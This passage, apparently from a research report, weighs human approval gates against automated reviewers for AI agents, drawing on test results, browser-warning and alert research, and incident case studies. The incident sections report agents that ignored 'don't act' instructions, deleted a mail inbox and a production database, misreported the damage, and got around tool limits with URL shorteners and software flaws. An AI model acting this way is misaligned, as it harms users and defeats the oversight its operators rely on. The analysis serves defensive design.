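The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so their reviewer, auto mode, had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that those models resist attacks, but it provides little evidence of how well auto mode works. Codex's sandbox and Auto-review together stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic commissioned the study, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

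### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged them. A model scored how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

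This is the only published comparison of its kind among these results. The difference is large, but it doesn't establish that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, and caught every harmful one. Among 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of sessions it flagged in each mode or the number of sessions it compared.

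Users also choose their mode, and many choose manual approval for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review well. But auto mode encourages longer sessions, which could hide some of its advantage because there is more time for something to go wrong.

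Broad permission rules may also explain part of the gap. In a manual session, a rule allowing all Python commands stays in effect, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends such rules. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the classifier's judgment from the benefit of suspending them.

The model that graded the sessions may also share the classifier's weaknesses. If both interpret "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a change's history, the classifier allows the action and the grader records it as requested, so the error is not counted in auto mode's total. Having people grade a random sample of sessions, without knowing which mode was used, would show how much this affects the total.

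Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish favourable numbers, since longer uninterrupted sessions make its product more useful. It also published less favourable ones, including the 17% miss rate, which makes selective reporting seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The company's controlled study of 1,053 testers avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode, though it has the limits described earlier.

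### How long agents wait for people

The published figures cover prompts and interruptions, but not how long a request waits for an answer. The closest substitute is Vorwerck's report that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

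At the accounts company, 115 requests an hour kept one reviewer busy 96% of the time and made each request wait about 12 minutes. A 200-fold reduction would leave roughly one request every two hours and almost no queue. With a personal coding agent, the wait depends more on whether the developer is at their desk. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. A single approval prompt soon after the start could have left it idle for the rest of the night.

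Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes. Customers keen to adopt it may have been more productive anyway, so the time saved by removing prompts may explain only part of the difference.

### Whether a person should still decide

Wang and colleagues argue that people can't be replaced as the final judges of what an agent may do. They base this partly on what products did in April 2026. They found none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone with the decision. That no longer holds, because auto mode, which was already in preview, makes this check and within months was the default in a major product. Adoption was also weak evidence, since companies may choose a control because it is simple to build or shifts the blame to the user.

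Their argument about missing information is stronger. Users rarely include everything that matters in a request, and a better model can't recover a fact that nobody gave it. One example is the phone call mentioned earlier, in which the supplier disputed an invoice.

But someone who clicks "approve" without reading doesn't contribute that knowledge either. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask about unclear software tasks raised their success rate by up to 74%. This is stronger support for asking people for missing facts, preferably before the work starts, than for asking them to approve every command. Claude Code already does some of this. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval in 11%.

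Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool a reviewer built on the same kind of model. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Designers can reduce this risk by hiding untrusted text from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, or by using a different model. Human reviewers can share a blind spot too, for example when the screen hides the account number. But a person who checks the payment against a separate record is harder to fool with hidden text in an invoice.

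Automated review may offer little protection against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. A human reviewing the same requests would face both problems, so they are a reason to add monitoring more than to require human approval.

Accountability is harder to hand over to a classifier, which can't be disciplined or sued. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens." But someone can be responsible without approving every action. A manager who decides which payments need human approval and checks the reviewer's error rate may have more control over the outcome than a clerk who approves hundreds of requests.

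Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer uses it for all his coding but checks each comment on a colleague's work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, but their caution matches its own advice. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode wasn't "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

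The accounts company can estimate what a clerk's review would add after an automated reviewer. Suppose the software catches 83% of harmful payments and wrongly refuses 0.4% of good ones, as auto mode did with coding actions. Under the earlier assumptions, it would save about $3.90 per $4,800 payment before its running costs. Because it would leave far fewer harmful payments for the clerk to find, review by a clerk who catches 60% of them would pay for itself only on payments above about $15,200, up from about $2,600 without the software.

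Those rates may not carry over to payments. An automated reviewer without access to the supplier's record might catch most duplicate payments but almost no forged account numbers. The clerk's review would still be as useful as before for catching forgeries. The company should plant both kinds of bad payment and measure the software's catch rate for each before it raises the limit for human approval.

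## Evidence from older forms of human sign-off

Records from deployed agents seldom show which approved actions were harmful. People have made comparable decisions in browsers, hospitals and airports for much longer, and researchers in those fields often know which answers were right. Their work can test a common belief about approval prompts, that people click through nearly every warning.

### Browser warnings that most people heeded

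A browser shows a full-page warning when a site may contain malware or may be a phishing site built to steal passwords, or when the browser can't confirm the site's identity. Specialists call the identity warning an SSL warning, after the encryption protocol. The user can leave or click through to the page.

In laboratories, most people clicked through. One study put SSL warnings in front of 100 participants, and 55% to 100% ignored them, depending on the browser and the site. But when other researchers repeated it, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording what people did on their own computers. They collected 25.4 million warnings over about two months from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data.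 The table gives the share that users clicked through:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six kinds of warning more than half the time, so the common belief that users ignore warnings is wrong as a general rule. The overall average hides this, with users clicking through roughly half of all 25.4 million warnings, mainly because Chrome's SSL warnings made up two-thirds of the total.

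The accuracy of the warnings probably explains part of the variation. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that was almost never wrong. SSL warnings often appear because a server is badly set up, and an earlier study found false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. Clicking through an SSL warning was therefore often the right decision.

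Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that accuracy doesn't explain. It arose partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked on every visit. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The warning's design also mattered. When Google's researchers showed a version of the Firefox warning in Chrome, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 30% to 44%.

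Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error more often and faster than other SSL errors. About half the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Users may have stopped reading, or they may have learned that this error was usually harmless.

Later findings are mixed. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed over 6,000 people just after they saw a real warning. Their reasons for heeding or ignoring it varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habit, dominated. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) still summarises the research as showing that users dismiss security notices more often than is desirable, which is a much weaker claim than "nearly always".

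Agent approval prompts are more like SSL warnings than malware warnings, because nearly all concern legitimate actions. The accounts company could make its prompts more like malware warnings by asking for approval only when a reliable check has found a problem, such as an account number that doesn't match the supplier's record.

### Prompts that are harder to dismiss

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, adding a bright blue button for leaving and hiding the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) that the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62% after the redesign was released. The researchers had also hoped to help people understand the threat, but in 7,537 survey responses, comprehension was low for every browser's wording, including theirs.

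Copying this design for payments could be a mistake. People usually lose little by leaving a web page, so a browser can push everyone toward the safe choice. But each wrongful refusal costs the accounts company $20. A design that made reviewers refuse an extra 25% of good payments would cost about $5 per payment, more than the $4.80 a perfect reviewer would save.

Extra clicks are not much of an obstacle. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. The number of clicks may matter less than what people have to click. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, tested warnings on 1,320 people. The warnings appeared over suspicious links in emails and showed the link's real address. Without a warning, people clicked 87.5% of the phishing links. With a warning, they clicked 49.2%, or 38.5% if they had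 to click the real address inside the warning to proceed.

Disabling the link for a few seconds also helped, though less, and a five-second delay worked no better than a two-second one. These restrictions made people less likely to click safe links that had been wrongly flagged, too. Most participants said they had felt safe clicking because they were in a study, so the click rates are probably too high, but the comparison between designs should still hold. An approval screen could use the same idea by making the account number itself the button that approves the payment.

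Prompts about harmless things can also make people less careful with prompts about dangerous ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notification that reported their score. Some got a security prompt after the first picture, and others after dismissing 14 notifications. One of these prompts asked for permission to see the user's location and looked much like the notifications. The published odds imply that about 25% of people accepted it after the first picture and 46% after the 14 notifications.

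Prompts that looked different showed no such rise. Some participants got a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security prompt, and they reacted no faster late in the task than at the start. Vance and colleagues take this as evidence of habit carried over from the notifications rather than fatigue. They acknowledge that participants may also have become absorbed in the task or better at it.

Brain scans are consistent with this explanation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment in which the response to a security warning had weakened by the second showing. Attention can recover after a break from the warnings.

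These results favour having an agent that asks about many kinds of action use a different screen for payments than for opening a file. The effect may not last if the payment screen itself appears thirty times a day.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari found that doctors had overridden 92% of the 7,098 alerts they examined at a Saudi hospital in 2020. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% elsewhere, and attributes them to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

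This looks like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, but an override doesn't mean that the doctor ignored the alert. In the Saudi records, the most common reasons doctors gave for keeping a prescription were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some may have picked whichever reason let them continue fastest. To find out how many overrides were justified, someone would have to check the patients' charts to see whether the monitoring took place.

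Alerts can be useful even when doctors dismiss most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites hospital studies linking software that issues such alerts to up to 81% fewer medication errors. It also warns that false alerts can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. To identify false allergy alerts, it checks patients' records for evidence that they tolerate the drug.

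Doctors accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and 912 of 949 (96%) when the patient had not. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again.

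The drugs and hospitals differ from those in the Saudi study, so that comparison doesn't test the effect of cutting alerts. But it shows that busy professionals can accept nearly every alert of a certain kind, if the alert concerns the particular patient and tells them something they didn't know. For the accounts agent, the equivalent would be "this supplier's account number changed yesterday" rather than "approve payment?"

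The comparison with hospitals has limits. A doctor wrote the prescription and has usually met the patient, so an override can reflect knowledge that the software lacks. The accounts clerk didn't choose the payment and may know nothing about the supplier. A doctor can also continue with a drug and watch for side effects, but the clerk may be unable to reverse a payment.

### Why people miss rare targets

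Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, they slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers during screening than six radiologists did when they later viewed all 100 scans together.

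Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such decisions, distinguishes how well people can tell good from bad from how much evidence they require before they call something bad. Suppose each payment gives the reviewer an impression of suspicion, a number x. For legitimate payments, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful ones, the mean is s and the spread is the same. (Psychologists write d′ for s, but d is already the catch rate here.) The reviewer refuses a payment when x exceeds a threshold t, so

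- harmful payments missed = Φ(t − s)
- legitimate payments refused = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s = 2.5 and t = 1, the reviewer misses 7% of harmful payments and refuses 16% of good ones. If t rises to 2, the reviewer misses 31% and refuses 2%. Misses have gone up about as much as in the baggage experiment, although the reviewer can tell good from bad exactly as well as before.

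Raising the threshold when bad cases are rare can be sensible. The threshold that minimises expected losses is

t = s/2 + (1/s)·ln[(1 − p)·B / (p·L)]

with p, B and L as before: the chance of harm, the cost of a wrongful refusal and the loss from a harmful payment. With 1 harmful payment in 1,000 and s = 2.5, the best threshold depends heavily on how the reviewer weighs the two mistakes:

| Weighing of mistakes | Threshold | Harmful payments missed | Good payments refused |
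|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 4.0 | 93% | Almost none |
| $20 against $4,800 | 1.8 | 25% | 3% |
| $20 against $48,000 | 0.9 | 5% | 18% |

A capable reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible would therefore miss 93% of harmful payments. A low catch rate, like the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, could mean that reviewers can't recognise danger, or that they can but demand too much evidence before refusing. The rate of wrongful refusals would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic didn't publish it. If reviewers demand too much evidence, the company could help by telling them what each mistake costs and not blaming them for reasonable refusals.

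The research strongly supports the idea of a moving threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2–5% of the time. Few tested rates below 1%, where the rate of fraudulent payments would probably lie.

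People also search less thoroughly for rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, traces most of the misses to moments when attention had drifted. A clerk whose mind has wandered isn't applying a strict threshold to the account number, so reminding the clerk what a missed forgery costs may do little good.

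### Planted weapons and planted invoices

Airports try to keep screeners alert with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards displays a message saying the weapon was added. This makes threats appear more common than they are and lets the airport measure each screener's performance.

Experiments give this remedy some support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also caused more false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

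In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead spread the planted targets through the task. This also reduced misses, but mainly for targets like the planted ones. When people searched for two rare letters, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for the planted letter's features, with no change in their threshold or in how many items they inspected. In breast screening, planted cases may add little to existing safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

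The accounts company could plant 20 bad payments among every 1,000 real ones. In the threshold model, a reviewer who treats both mistakes as equally bad would then miss 62% of harmful payments instead of 93%. That would save about $1.50 per $4,800 payment, and reviewing the planted payments would cost about a cent. But this calculation assumes that planting lowers the threshold, which Becker and colleagues didn't find. If reviewers only learn what the planted payments look like, the company would catch more forgeries of the kind it planted and miss the rest. It should vary the planted payments, with changed account numbers, duplicate invoices, wrong amounts and messages to the wrong recipient.

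In the combined results, thresholds rose more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmations teaches people that targets are rare. The company should therefore tell reviewers when they miss a planted payment, but not each time they correctly approve a good one.

An approval prompt also differs from an X-ray image because it may leave out what the reviewer needs to check, such as the account number. A weapon is somewhere in the image, so a careful screener has a chance of finding it. Planting test payments is harder to do safely than planting test images, because a reviewer may approve one. An airport can remove the picture, but the accounts company needs its software to recognise each planted payment and never send it.

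### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system called PxDx let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from the trade outlet Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month.

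At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent as long on each case as the volunteers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger (33 seconds), they would have needed about 2,750 hours.

Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California. They say that state rules required a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim and that Cigna relied on the algorithm instead, The Hospitalist reports. According to HealthLeaders, the complaint alleges that doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. HealthLeaders also reports that a US House committee opened an investigation. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, not court findings.

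Cigna's defence would be reasonable for some decisions. If a fixed rule can settle a claim correctly, a doctor's brief look adds nothing, and the honest approach is to apply the rule automatically and give patients an easy way to appeal. But many states require a doctor to review the file, so a one-second signature can make an automatic decision look like a medical one.

An agent's approval screen could produce the same result with a "select all" button. The accounts company can check its log for this by dividing each reviewer's time by the number of payments they approved. Cigna's incentives were different, because a denial saves an insurer money when the patient doesn't appeal, and the hurried review harmed people outside the company. If the accounts clerk hurries, the company loses its own money, so it has a reason to fix the problem. A company whose agent sends messages or makes decisions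 about other people is in a position more like Cigna's.

### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

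These obligations don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that some high-risk rules won't apply until 2028. Annex III would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that only pays invoices.

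Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, few people noticed the attacks when their only warning was an opening disclaimer. A reviewer with automation bias may be paying attention and still trust the machine's answer over their own, so the problem differs from a raised threshold or a wandering mind. Showing reviewers the evidence before the agent's recommendation might help, but a reminder to concentrate probably wouldn't.

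In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects to laws of this kind more broadly. Green argues that people can't reliably do the job such policies give them, so the policies provide a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human overseer, and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green adds that no overseer can fix an algorithm that is itself inaccurate or unfair. Similarly, a clerk who can reject individual payments can't fix an agent that keeps misreading invoices.

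Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's premise is too general. Browser users heeded most malware warnings, and doctors accepted 96% of one kind of alert, so people can make good use of accurate, specific information. The Act also has other requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and accuracy, so the human oversight in Article 14 isn't meant to substitute for a sound system. And if a government has already decided to use an algorithm, removing the reviewer could leave the people affected with less protection.

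These replies show that oversight can work, but an agency whose overseers catch almost no errors could still formally comply. Green's concern about false security would be much weaker if the agency had to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch and publish the result. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it doesn't set a catch rate or require that test.

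## Incidents in which approval failed or was missing

In several of the best-known incidents with AI agents, the agent took the harmful action without asking anyone for approval, so no reviewer had a chance to stop it. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit involved no AI agent, but it shows how approval can fail when people review an action and their screen shows it incorrectly.

### The agent that deleted its user's mail

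In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email. In posts that Willison reproduced, Yue said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting anyway. She lost hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

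Yue says her inbox was so big that the software summarised the conversation to make room, and the summary left out her instruction. Zhu and colleagues had warned that this could happen. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. That inbox was too small to need summarising, so the test couldn't have revealed the problem.

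Yue noticed quickly. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue later called this a rookie mistake, though she was paying attention and made the right decision. The problem was that her decision didn't control what the agent did. Yan cites the case as evidence that once an agent is acting on its own, a person may step in too late. A harness that held each deletion until she answered would have prevented this, regardless of what the summary left out. A typed request would have made her answer easy, since "Delete 400 messages" is clearly not a suggestion. She could also have given the agent read-only access to her mail, which is all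 it needed to make suggestions.

Yue tried to stop the agent with the messages "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command for this, the single word "stop". If they were right, the software may have treated all three messages as ordinary conversation because none matched the command exactly.

Software should be strict about what counts as approval, but it should pause the agent on any message that might mean "stop". If the accounts agent pauses by mistake because someone wrote "don't stop at the first invoice", the company loses only a minute. The harness should check for these messages without relying on the model. A stop button on the phone would be even better.

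### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was several days into an experiment with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. Although he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, the agent deleted his production database, which held live data.

Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and he posted screenshots in which it wrote that it had disregarded this directive (SFist, 2025). Both the freeze and the directive were instructions to the model, so this case resembles Yue's. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox that let the agent write to the production database during a development task.

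The agent's messages afterwards are poor evidence of the cause. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce that explanation whether or not it is true. The agent was also wrong about the damage. According to LatestLY, Lemkin said the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier one was impossible. The rollback worked, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

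In this case the agent's mistake made the loss look worse than it was. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous in an approval request, because a reviewer might approve a deletion after reading that it was easy to undo, so the agent shouldn't fill in the reversibility field.

A typed request would probably have helped Lemkin, who had asked to see every change and seems likely to have refused one labeled "Delete, production database". The target field matters most here because developers delete test databases all the time, and someone could have approved a prompt that said only "Reset the database?" thinking it meant the test copy. But approval shouldn't have been needed during a freeze, since a standing rule of "never" for changes to production would have blocked the command without depending on anyone's attention.

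Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

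Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because, like credential confinement, it puts the live data out of the agent's reach. The developer still has to move finished changes into production, and an approval gate would be most useful at that step.

### Kiro and the disputed interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused it. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

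Amazon disputes this. It says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told Reuters that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

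In both accounts, it is undisputed that an AI tool was involved and that someone had more access than they should have had. The accounts differ over which of these to call the cause. Both matter for the design of an approval gate, because the agent proposed a destructive change and the excess access let it through.

The Verge reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, the agent could bypass the approval requirement, and a better reviewer couldn't have helped because nobody sent the change for review. A verifier in front of the live system could have blocked it by refusing any change without two valid approvals, whatever permissions the operator held.

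There may have been another approval step. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". The engineer may have approved the deletion or changed the default earlier. An engineer who approved "recreate the environment" might have refused a request that named the live service and gave the expected hours of downtime, but the wording would have made no difference if the engineer had turned the prompts off.

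Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, so the person who sets an agent's task can no longer also approve its actions there.

The argument about AI's role continued in March 2026, when Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a briefing note for a meeting in Amazon's shopping business, which is separate from AWS. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Fortune also reports Amazon's statement that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

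Requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes could help if the engineer sees what will change on the live system and has time to check it. But where most engineers use AI tools, the rule would cover most changes. Senior engineers could then get as many requests as the accounts clerk with 115 an hour, and have the same reason to skim them. A rule based on what a change could break would send them fewer requests and also cover dangerous changes written by hand.

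### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transfer. The approvers saw one transaction on their screens but authorised a different one, as *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains.

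In this incident, the approval gate held the transfer until the right people signed. Their signatures were genuine and covered the transaction that ran, so checking signatures or comparing fingerprints would have found nothing wrong. The approval failed because the request didn't show the reviewers the real action.

Requiring three people to approve didn't help either, because they all saw the same false details, and any additional approvers would have seen them too.

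According to Communications of the ACM, the signers had a separate hardware device but approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. This suggests more careful reviewers might have stopped the theft, though how much blame the signers deserve depends on what the device could show them. If it showed only an unreadable string of characters, looking harder would have achieved little. A typed request on the device, with the recipient and the effect of the transaction in plain words, would have given them something to compare.

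For transfers this large, even very slow checking is worth the money. If three signers each spent an hour confirming a transfer through a separate channel, at $60 an hour, the check would cost $180. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $1.5 billion theft in about 8 million transfers. That much checking would be excessive for the accounts agent's $4,800 payment, but a company whose agent can move its entire reserves should plan for transfers of that size.

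### Claude's workarounds in tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers, mostly during tests. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. It reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee. It used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

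On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved killing through the Philadelphia police's public web form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained the form.

None of the four categories involves a person approving an action. In most cases Claude found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. An approval gate is therefore useful only if the agent can't reach the same result by another route.

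The address-shortening cases suggest one such route. A short web address doesn't show where it leads, so a gate that checked only the address in the tool call could approve a page that it would have blocked under its full name. The target field would need to contain the final destination. A typed request would have made the police tip easy to refuse, because it would have named the police department and shown the invented text. But automated tests can run in very large numbers, and having a person review every form would defeat their purpose. Running such tests on copies of websites would take less effort and would not involve the police.

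*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took the blunter step of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic says these tools blocked every case it described. That is a reasonable first test, but the developers already knew about those cases, and the next workaround may be different.

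Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control that acts before a person reviews the action. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, so the block doesn't depend on anyone responding in time. The accounts company could block payments to accounts on a fraud list in the same way, since a clerk's approval would add only a chance of error.

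### Estimating rates from incidents

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Yue's account, for example, shows that an agent can forget an instruction to ask first. A case can also reveal a mechanism that engineers can test for, such as an instruction disappearing from a summary or an agent inheriting its operator's permissions. The accounts company doesn't need to know how common these failures are before checking for them.

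Case reports don't show how often these incidents happen, because they don't say how many similar uses there were in total. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which Claude did these things. The other cases lack a count of people who used OpenClaw, Replit or Kiro for similar work without losing anything.

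Even with a denominator, the rate can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's scans allow at least three estimates of how common such cases were:

| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
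|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests in the first scan, where Claude might have had internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts in the wider scan with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

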